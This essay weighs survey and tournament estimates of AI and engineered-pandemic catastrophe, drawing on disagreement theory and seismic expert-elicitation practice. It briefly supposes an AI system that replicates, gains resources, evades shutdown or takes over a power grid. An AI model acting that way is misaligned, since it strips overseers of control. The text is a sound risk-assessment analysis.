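The best reason to use published estimates is that other people can check the reasoning behind them. Fodor could answer Ord's book factor by factor, and readers then challenged Fodor's inputs. Nobody can do this with an anonymous survey answer of 5%. But many authors don't provide enough reasoning to check. Beard and colleagues found that few individual estimates came with a statement of uncertainty, and suspect that authors leave it out for fear of looking less credible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number" about an estimate he gave in 2019.

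In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He notes that nobody can score a forecast of everyone's death, and he quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford adds that people make predictions to get attention, build a reputation or pass the time, and he worries that talk of AI doom distracts from dangers like nuclear war. He views AIRO, the dashboard of AI forecasts, more favorably because it also covers smaller disasters that people can observe and learn from.

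Some of this criticism applies to any probability of extinction, including those from tournaments. But the official still needs one, because refusing the safeguard on the grounds that nobody knows *p* has the same result as deciding that *p* is below 4%.

Harford's better argument comes from a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't thought seriously about what form that computing would take, and much of the demand was for laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still useless to the company. An official with a perfect figure for *p* would be in a similar position, because testing AI models does nothing about a pathogen made without AI, and screening DNA orders won't stop an AI system from taking over a power grid. To choose between these precautions, the official has to read each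 author's account of how the catastrophe would happen, which the lists leave out.

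## Is disagreement that survives debate a sign of deep uncertainty or of error?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments, yet their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%, respectively. An official might conclude that the evidence is consistent with both figures and keep both in the range. But one side may have made a mistake, in which case its figure shouldn't be used as a bound.

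### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't "agree to disagree" if they have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge. Having a common prior means that they would believe the same thing if they had the same information. Their estimates are common knowledge if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

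Let *A* be the disputed event, *q*₁ and *q*₂ the two estimates, and *E* everything that is common knowledge between the two people. Given *E*, the first person might have seen any of several things in private, but her estimate must be *q*₁ in every case, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over those cases gives

P(*A* | *E*) = *q*₁

The same reasoning for the second person gives P(*A* | *E*) = *q*₂. Both people use the same P, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

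*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how people could reach agreement just by exchanging estimates. Suppose somebody draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and Nina and Omar each estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Nina learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Omar learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what the other could have learned.

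The card is a 1, so Nina says one third and Omar says one half. Omar would have said zero if the card were 5 or higher, so Nina learns that it is at most 4. She already knew it was at most 3, so she says one third again. If the card had been a 4, she would now be certain of it. Omar infers from her repeated answer that it isn't a 4, so he also says one third, and they agree without showing each other their evidence.

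Nina's second answer could have looked stubborn to a listener. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) construct cases in which two people repeat conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody disagrees with someone who claims certainty. A transcript of the 2022 tournament therefore can't prove by itself that anyone was irrational. But the 1982 paper also finds that long delays are very rare, and that people with a common prior will almost always agree after one step. Months of stalemate would be a remarkable coincidence if the forecasters had shared a prior.

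Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reach the harsher conclusion that typical disagreements are dishonest. Versions of Aumann's result still hold, they note, if people are only nearly sure of each other's honesty, or have biases that they try to correct. Different priors do allow lasting disagreement, and Cowen and Hanson blame most people's prior belief that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this self-flattery in others, so when they disagree because of it, they break a standard they apply to everyone else, usually without noticing. Cowen and Hanson call this dishonest, but they don't mean that people lie about their beliefs.

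Their theory also implies that nobody should be able to predict which way the other person will differ next. If John says a car is six years old and Mary answers three, she shouldn't expect his next figure to be above three, because he should already have taken her answer into account. In practice, she can usually predict that it will be higher. A sceptic in the 2023 project could likewise have predicted that the concerned group's next forecast would be far above 0.12%.

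The accusation of self-flattery seems to fit that project too, since each group expected to learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising news. That is a good reason if those peers do reason better. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions, so neither group's record gives it much reason to prefer its own members.

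However, Aumann's conditions are hard to meet. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that obstacles to sharing data can also keep honest estimates from becoming common knowledge. Engineered pandemics are a clear example, because the tournament's organisers kept catastrophe from pathogens out of the debates. The gap between the biological risk experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.8% was therefore never tested in debate, so the official shouldn't read it as a stalemate.

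### Same years, different lessons

Two people can look at the same evidence and never agree if they are unsure what it means. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study this possibility for people who always update their beliefs correctly.

Suppose Nina and Omar both start with a 20% probability that advanced AI is dangerous, in the sense that it will eventually cause a catastrophe. Nina thinks a dangerous technology would produce a visible disaster in half of all five-year periods. Omar thinks dangerous systems would behave well until they were strong enough to win. Then five years pass without a disaster. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies the odds of danger by

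P(quiet period | dangerous) / P(quiet period | safe)

which is one half for Nina and one for Omar, if both expect quiet whenever AI is safe. The last column of the table is for someone who starts out giving each reading a 50% chance of being right.

| Quiet five-year periods | Nina | Omar | Someone unsure which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 20% | 13.5% |
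| 3 | 3.0% | 20% | 12.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 11.1% |

After 15 years, Nina's estimate is below the official's 4% threshold and Omar's hasn't changed. Talking won't resolve their disagreement, because they have the same information.

People who are unsure how to read the evidence can get stuck too. If *h* is the probability someone gives to Nina's reading at the start, then *n* quiet periods multiply the odds of danger by

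*h*/2ⁿ + (1 − *h*)

which never falls below 1 − *h*. Someone who starts with *h* at 50% will never go below 11.1%, while someone who starts at 99% will end up near 0.25%. Both consider both readings and both see the same quiet years, yet their final estimates differ by a factor of about 45.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about the evidence can keep people disagreeing. In one example, two people watch a long series of signals about which of two theories is true. One is almost sure that the signals are right 70% of the time, the other is almost sure of 71%, and each leaves a small chance that the signals mean nothing. If the true figure is 70%, the first person learns which theory is true. The second sees a pattern he didn't expect, decides that the signals mean nothing and goes back to his prior. Each confidently expects to learn the truth and the other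 to fail. If they began by giving one of the theories probabilities of one third and two thirds, their final estimates will always be at least one third apart.

People often start doubting their instruments when results surprise them. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that nuclear residue at three sites would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, while residue everywhere in the country would look like a faulty measurement. However, their result depends on how people treat surprising patterns. If the probability people give to such patterns falls off as quickly as on a bell curve, agreement is secure.

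The participants in the 2023 project seemed to start from different pictures of the world. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. A quiet decade would probably reassure the sceptics more than it would the concerned group.

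Cowen and Hanson would ask where those starting points came from. Suppose Nina believes that she and Omar could just as easily have ended up with each other's outlook, and that how dangerous AI is had no bearing on who got which. Then she has no reason to trust her own outlook more than his. Acemoglu and colleagues show that people can disagree forever without updating incorrectly, but they take the priors as given, so their model can't show that the sceptics' and the concerned group's starting points were equally sensible.

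### Signs that somebody is wrong

Karger and colleagues suspect confirmation bias in the tournament. That bias would suggest that somebody is wrong, but an official should first consider more ordinary explanations for the persistent disagreement.

One possible explanation for the lasting disagreement is that the tournament paid people for persuading others but not for being persuaded. Weak incentives explain why a biased forecaster might not bother to correct the bias, but not why someone who found an argument convincing would refuse to change a forecast when they had nothing to lose by doing so.

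Uneven engagement explains the 2022 disagreement better than the 2023 one. One participant in 2022 recalled that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when many were tired and nobody had to post in the forum any more. The 2023 project fixed much of this with hourly pay and moderated calls. Its sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and its concerned participants 31. If effort produced agreement, the sceptics should have moved much further, but their median forecast rose by a factor of 1.2 while the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.25. Only one of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited something like a new argument against extinction, about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

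More time might have helped. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from 250 to about 167, so the gap shrank by about 7% on a logarithmic scale. If each eight-week project shrank it by the same share, halving it would take nine projects, or about 720 hours of each sceptic's time, and the concerned group's median would still be 16 times the sceptics'. This estimate is optimistic, because some of the movement was a response to political news about AI.

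Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project had tested four explanations for the disagreement. He thinks the evidence counts against two of them, poor engagement and different expectations about the next few years, and favours the other two, different long-run expectations and deeper differences in worldview. This supports deep uncertainty more than error, although a worldview can also be mistaken.

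Scientists who collaborate with their opponents don't always change their minds either, even though they can run experiments. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects described some updating when asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group said the work had shown when each side's intuition held. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will cause extinction, so the lack of movement in 2023 is weaker evidence of error than it first appears.

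It is also hard to tell a biased person from a reasonable one by how they treat unwelcome evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an economist who believes that people have little influence on their peers and therefore distrusts a study that finds a large effect. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, so distrust that looks like confirmation bias may be reasonable.

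### How far should equals move?

Philosophers have asked what two people should do when they find they disagree and each regards the other as a peer, meaning someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

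Adam Elga defends a general version of this advice. He argues that before thinking about a disputed question, people should estimate how likely they are to be right if they and the other person disagree, and keep to that estimate when they do disagree. For peers the probability is 50%, so neither may count the disagreement itself as evidence that the other has made a mistake.

Thomas Kelly objects that averaging peers' estimates ignores what the evidence supports. In one of his examples, the evidence justifies only 30% confidence in a claim, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Averaging would take them both to 80%, and Kelly doesn't believe their agreement could make 80% reasonable. He thinks people should consider their peers' opinions together with the original evidence, so someone who assessed the evidence correctly may not have to move as far as someone who didn't.

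Kelly's objection is convincing but gives the official little practical help. Following the evidence is good advice for someone who can tell what it supports, but both sides in 2023 believed they were following it. Elga's rule is easier for an outsider to apply, because it relies on what the official knew about the two sides before hearing their answers.

Even people who agree to split the difference between 0.12% and 20% could disagree by a factor of more than six, because the midpoint is about 10% on an ordinary scale and about 1.5% on a logarithmic one.

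The advice also applies only to peers, and Elga recognises that people in a deep dispute may not see each other as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so Ann thinks Beth has already got much wrong. Ann can therefore expect to be right more often than Beth without first assuming that she is right about abortion.

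The same reasoning would excuse both sides in the AI dispute. A sceptic who thinks long theoretical arguments usually fail will think less of someone who relies on them, who will in turn think less of the sceptic for ignoring them. But if people count every disagreement on a related question against each other, they will have less reason to listen as their disagreements multiply. An independent track record would help settle who is a peer, and the groups' similar scores on short-range forecasts give the official some reason to treat them as peers.

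### What each reading means for the bounds

If both sides are reasonable, the official should keep both figures. Choosing one would mean claiming to know how to interpret the evidence when the people who have studied it longest disagree.

If one side is wrong, the official should drop its figure, but first has to work out which side it is. Getting this wrong is more costly in one direction. In the original example, the safeguard costs 4 units and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. If the experts' 12% is right, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 12 units, so refusing it wastes a net benefit of 8. If the superforecasters' 2.13% is right, it prevents an expected loss of only 2.13 units, so funding it wastes 1.87. An official who wants the best result on average should therefore drop the experts only if the probability that they are the ones in error is above

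8 / (8 + 1.87) ≈ 81%

Knowing that somebody has made a mistake is far from being 81% sure who made it. Confirmation bias wouldn't identify who was wrong, since both sides could have it. If both are wrong in opposite directions, the range between them still contains the truth, but if they are wrong in the same direction, dropping either one will leave the official with a bad range.

Officials may also react badly to the disagreement itself. If two advisers both say the risk is somewhere between 2% and 12%, maxmin gives the same answer as it would if one said 2% and the other said 12%, because the bounds are the same. But in experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people prefer sources that agree on a vague claim to sources that make precise, conflicting claims. They also tend to trust conflicting sources less.

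Professionals react similarly. In a 2007 study, Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance against risks with uncertain probabilities. They charged more when the uncertainty came from conflicting estimates than when it came from a single imprecise estimate.

Some of this extra caution may be sensible, because a conflict shows that at least one precise estimate is wrong. But the caution also gives ministries a reason to press their advisers for a joint statement that the risk is "between 2% and 12%". This might make the official more comfortable without improving the estimate. It would also hide which adviser believes what, so the official would find it harder to drop a figure if evidence of a mistake turned up later.

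Asking each adviser for a private range would be more useful. Cowen and Hanson mention a proposal by the philosopher Isaac Levi that people who hold sets of probabilities disagree only if their sets don't overlap. At the end of the 2023 project, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Both people might have accepted a range from 1% to 4%, and if so, they didn't disagree in Levi's sense. That can't be true of many pairs, given how far apart the two groups' medians were.

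### Observations that would separate the readings

Organisers could learn more by testing how people change their minds than by holding another debate.

| Observation | If both sides are reasonable | If somebody is looking for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters say how a result would change their estimate, and then the result arrives | They move about as far as they said | They move less when the result is unwelcome |
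| Organisers randomly offer some debaters much more money for accuracy on related short-range questions | The gap stays about the same | The gap narrows among the better paid |
| Researchers follow many forecasters' estimates for years | Changes average out to about zero | Changes tend to run in a predictable direction |
| Undecided people study both cases for months | They spread out between the two sides | Most end up near one side |

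None of these tests is perfect. Undecided people might follow the better writers, and a single piece of news can push everyone's estimates the same way for a while. The first test is the most useful because it can also show who is resisting the evidence.

Participants in the 2023 project have already supplied half of what that test needs by saying how new evidence would change their estimates. The median sceptic said their estimate of the risk would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown. If evaluators find this and the sceptics stay at 0.1%, the official will have good evidence that the sceptics have made an error.

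The test is weaker for the concerned group. One member, Yael, expected to lower her estimate by only 3.5 percentage points if evaluators found nothing by the deadline. If she didn't lower it, that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation in her estimate. The organisers could strengthen the test by asking all 11 concerned participants again in 2030, since a shortfall too small to notice in one person might show up in the group's average.

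## Which rule for admitting sources should a decision maker use?

By 2030 it may be clearer whether the sceptics or the concerned forecasters are resisting the evidence, but the official has to decide about the safeguard now. Until someone can show which group is wrong, the official needs a rule for which sources may set the bounds. Suppose each source contributes only its median, so that the rule doesn't have to settle how to weight the people within each source.

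### Five rules

The official could admit only domain experts, who know things about AI or pathogens that outsiders don't. The main objection is that many people who study a risk took up the subject because they feared it. LEAP avoided much of this problem by selecting experts based on their publications and jobs.

An official who worries about experts' motives might admit only superforecasters. But superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions, and they did worse than the experts at forecasting AI progress. Their defenders can fairly reply that nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes, and that superforecasters' habit of starting from base rates gives them some protection against being swayed by a vivid story.

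An official who admits every source never has to judge between them. But a maxmin decision maker will then follow whichever source gives the highest probability of catastrophe, which seems like a poor way to make policy. The best defence of admitting every source is that an official who can't tell which one is right has no good reason to leave any out.

A decision maker could also admit any source that passes stated tests. For example, its figure must be recent and refer to the right outcome and deadline, and the group's members must not have been selected for their opinion of the risk. Dario Amodei's 25% would fail because he specified neither extinction nor a date, although the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The objection is that whoever writes the tests can pick ones that produce the answer they want. But critics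 can see the tests and argue about them, which they can't do with an official's unexplained preference for one group.

Finally, the official could use different sources for different steps of a risk, since nobody's training covers all of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a six-parameter model that draws on case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. Errors can multiply across the steps, but some steps provide feedback that lets experts correct at least part of the estimate.

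### How nuclear regulators choose

Assessing earthquake hazards at nuclear plants also requires judgments about rare events. In the 1980s, two major studies of plants in the central and eastern United States, both based on expert assessments, reached significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity-industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its most important conclusion was that such differences came from procedure, not technical disagreement. Procedure may also explain why LEAP's experts gave 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the XPT's gave 12%, since the organisers recruited them so differently.

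The committee's 1997 guidelines aim to represent the "center, body, and range of the views of the informed technical ...", as NRC quotes them. Being informed means knowing the data assembled for the study and having taken part in its discussions. Nobody meets that definition when a study begins, so the US Geological Survey (USGS), in a 2009 review of experience with the guidelines, called the community a hypothetical construct. A study's organisers try to work out what all the qualified people would think if they had seen the same data and heard the same arguments, rather than what the few people they hired believed beforehand.

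To do this, they give people different jobs. Each proponent argues for one model. In the most elaborate studies, a panel of evaluators questions the proponents, sets aside its own earlier opinions and builds a distribution meant to represent the whole community, while a separate panel reviews the work throughout. Because evaluators don't represent their own views, USGS says choosing them isn't a "sampling problem" in which every viewpoint needs the right number of supporters. For a study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear-waste site in Nevada, the organisers picked ten experts from 70 candidates. USGS adds that scientists who made their names by insisting they were right and others wrong do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

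The current version, NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, describes the goal as capturing the range of "technically defensible interpretations". Evaluators have to consider every relevant model, drop those they don't find credible and record why. NRC tells them not to keep an indefensible model at a low weight just to look inclusive. It also warns against too narrow a range, because people tend to underestimate their uncertainty and may look only at published models.

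This procedure can't guarantee a good range. According to NRC, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the defensible interpretations, and if one existed there would be no need for the study. USGS says the only way to verify the result would be to repeat the whole process with different people, which nobody had done. There are also few people to choose from. USGS counted only five or six acknowledged leaders in American ground-motion research, and the same names had appeared in one big study after another for 20 years or more.

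An official can't use the seismologists' output directly in maxmin either. The seismologists produce a distribution, in which an extreme but defensible model can have a small weight. Maxmin uses only the ends of the range, so a model that barely passed would count as much as the best one. Deciding which models to drop therefore matters more for the official than for the seismologists.

### The European food regulator's approach

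The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also uses experts' judgments when data are missing. Its *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* places the selection of experts in the preparation phase, after the problem is defined and before anyone gives an estimate. It also specifies who manages each phase, from defining the problem to the final documentation. An official who followed this order would choose the panel before learning what its members thought. EFSA also commissioned courses to train its staff and experts in the method, which Sahlin, Colson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, so it doesn't rely on subject knowledge alone.

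EFSA requires its experts to declare their interests, publishes the declarations and applies an independence policy to prevent conflicts. A strict version of this test would be awkward for AI because it might exclude both people with shares in AI companies and risk specialists whose employers depend on donors who fear AI. Superforecasters would mostly pass. The test could therefore lower the upper bound a great deal, even though it doesn't screen for opinions.

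### Does AI risk have an informed community?

A decision maker has plenty of people to choose from. The 272 experts in the 2026 Delphi study came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But these experts wouldn't count as informed in the committee's sense unless they had all worked through the same evidence.

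Seismologists can compare their ground-motion models with recordings of real earthquakes, and researchers who forecast AI capabilities can compare their forecasts with test results from new AI systems. There are no comparable data on AI takeovers, so evaluators would struggle to agree on which models of a takeover were indefensible. A sceptic might want to drop the comparison with species that humans wiped out, while a concerned evaluator might want to drop the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they would be back to their original argument.

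That doesn't rule the approach out, since the informed community in a seismic study also has to be created. The 2023 adversarial collaboration already had shared reading, specialists to question and moderated debate. It lacked evaluators, because all 22 participants came with a position and reported their own beliefs. A follow-up could recruit ten people with no settled view, have both sides present to them, and then ask them what range of probabilities an informed person could defend. This might take a while, since the main Yucca Mountain earthquake study and a similar one in Switzerland each lasted four years.

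For engineered pandemics, there is better evidence about outbreaks and laboratory work, but biosecurity specialists can't safely put everything they know into a shared database. A small group with security clearance could see it all. Outsiders couldn't then check the group's reasons, and the seismologists' method depends heavily on documentation that a reader can follow.

### What each rule gives today

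These are the group figures that match the official's question, although the 2008 survey's match is only approximate because it asked about at least a billion deaths instead of a tenth of humanity.

| Source | Date | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Engineered-pandemic catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 (old) | 2.13% | 0.8% |
| XPT specialists in each risk | 2022 (old) | 12% | 3% |
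| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 5% | None |
| AIRO's AI models | September 2026 | 12.3% | None comparable |
| Oxford conference survey | 2008 (very old) | 5% | 10% |
| General public | – | None | None |

AIRO does forecast human-caused epidemics, but they can reach its thresholds through illness or economic damage as well as deaths.

The next table applies the rules to a safeguard that is worth funding if the upper bound is above 4%. The stated tests are the three described earlier. They cover the outcome and deadline, the age of the figure (two years at most), and how people joined the group.

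| Rule | AI: bounds | AI: decision | Pandemic: bounds | Pandemic: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 5% (2026) to 12% (2022, old) | Fund | 3% (2022, old) | Refuse |
| Superforecasters only | 2.13% (2022, old) | Refuse | 0.8% (2022, old) | Refuse |
| Every source | 2.13% (2022, old) to 12.3% (2026) | Fund | 0.8% (2022, old) to 10% (2008, very old) | Fund |
| Stated tests | 5% to 12.3% (both 2026) | Fund | None | No range |
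| Different sources by step | 2% to 10% (both 2026) | Depends on AI progress | None | No range |

For AI, the official would clearly refuse to fund the safeguard only on the superforecasters' figure, which is four years old. If their median has risen by 88% since 2022, the official would fund it on their judgment too. Public opinion wouldn't change the result for an official who admits every source, because it would only raise the upper bound. American adults gave extinction from AI a median probability of 15% in 2023, and they should give a catastrophe about that much or more.

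The official's decision would be harder if the safeguard were slightly more expensive. If it cost 0.6% of the loss, the threshold would be 6%. The estimates from LEAP's experts alone would then no longer justify the safeguard, but those from AIRO or the 2022 experts still would.

The step-by-step rule takes its bounds from the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports from LEAP's experts for slow and rapid AI progress. If these are the only two possible scenarios, the experts' overall 5% implies a roughly 38% chance of rapid progress. The official could get that chance from someone else, such as robotics specialists, since the rapid scenario includes physical work. If they said 20%, the risk would be about 3.6% and the official would refuse. The dispute would then be about progress in robotics, which people will be able to check in a few years, instead of about catastrophe.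 But both bounds still come from one panel, and nobody has replaced them with estimates from specialists in security or government.

### No recent figure for engineered pandemics

There is much less evidence on engineered pandemics, and the biological risk experts' median is based on only seven answers. The official would reject the safeguard using either group's median, and would fund it only if the rule admitted an informal survey from 2008.

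As a substitute, the tournament's forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity can serve only as ceilings, because those deaths could be a tenth of the number in a catastrophe. Williams reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave such a pathogen a 4% chance and biological risk experts gave it 10.25%. The one recent ceiling is no more helpful. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2026 LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, so the chance of one from an engineered pandemic could be above or below 4%.

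The choice of source might still not matter if a safeguard is effective enough. In 2025, the experts forecast that DNA screening combined with protections on AI models would remove about 68% of epidemic risk. Nobody has estimated the reduction for catastrophes, but if it were the same, spending 0.4% of the loss on these measures would be justified when the probability of catastrophe was above about 0.6%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.8% is above that threshold.

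### If individuals set the upper bound

All these bounds change if the official takes them from individuals instead of group medians. The XPT's published 95th percentile of 37% is for extinction from AI, but anyone who gives extinction that probability should give a catastrophe about that much or more.

| Upper bound for AI catastrophe by 2100, from the XPT (2022, old) | Probability | Most the safeguard could cost, as a share of the loss |
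|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 2.13% | 0.21% |
| AI experts' median | 12% | 1.2% |
| 95th percentile of all participants | About 37% or more | About 3.7% or more |

Using the 95th percentile instead of the experts' median at least triples the upper bound, and using it instead of the superforecasters' median multiplies the bound by at least 17.

Taking the bound from the most worried forecaster also makes the choice between groups nearly pointless. Suppose superforecasters' estimates form a bell curve around 2.13% on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. About 29% of them would then be above 4%, so an official who admitted only superforecasters but used their highest estimate would also fund the safeguard. Using the highest forecast instead of the median matters less for AIRO, whose highest forecast for 2050 was only a quarter above its median.

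### Can one extreme source dictate policy?

Critics of admitting every source say it lets the most extreme person decide. When the bounds come from group medians, one person has very little power, because even an extremely high answer can move the median no further than the next person's answer. That protection is weaker in a group of seven, where the answers may be far apart, and it disappears if individuals set the bounds.

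An extreme group is a bigger danger. If the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security had asked their attendees about an AI catastrophe by 2100, an official who admitted every source would have had to include the answer. Anyone who sells safeguards could commission a survey of people likely to be worried. A company that opposed the spending couldn't offset that survey with its own, because a median of 0.01% wouldn't lower the upper bound. Under the unanimity rule, the company's survey alone would be enough to block the safeguard.

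So the objection is right that the official shouldn't admit everyone. The official should exclude a source for how it chose its members or what it asked them, whether its number is high or low. Excluding numbers because they are high would narrow the range exactly where knowledge is weakest, and the NRC guidelines already warn that ranges come out too narrow.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the numbers

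The opposite worry is also justified, because an analyst can pick tests to get the desired answer. A test of forecasting record admits the superforecasters and leads to refusal, while a test of age excludes them and leads to funding. Both tests sound reasonable. An analyst can also select within a group. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.38%, but it was 0.088% among the fifth of them who best predicted other people's forecasts.

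How much an analyst can sway the decision by choosing sources depends on the risk. The table's five figures for an AI catastrophe can form 31 sets of sources, and only one, the superforecasters alone, leads to refusal. For engineered pandemics, three figures form seven sets. The four that include the 2008 survey lead to funding and the other three to refusal, so an analyst could get either answer just by deciding whether an 18-year-old survey is too old. These counts weight silly and sensible combinations equally, but they show where to look for manipulation.

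Stated tests are the best of the five rules if the official writes them down before seeing the figures. The official can no longer do that for 2.13% and 12%, which everyone in the field already knows, but could still ask statisticians from another field to write the tests from descriptions of the sources that omit the numbers. The ministry could also publish the tests before LEAP next asks about catastrophe, and have outside reviewers check that officials followed them.

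Using the same tests for every risk would also help. An official who favours experts because their estimates justify spending on AI would have to accept that, at the same threshold, their 3% estimate for pandemics doesn't justify spending on pandemics.

The official also needs a fallback for when no source passes the tests, as is now the case for engineered pandemics. They could use the 2022 figures, marked as old, while paying for a new survey of perhaps 50 biologists and biosecurity specialists, chosen by discipline. Before sending invitations, the ministry should commit to using the survey's median, whatever it is.
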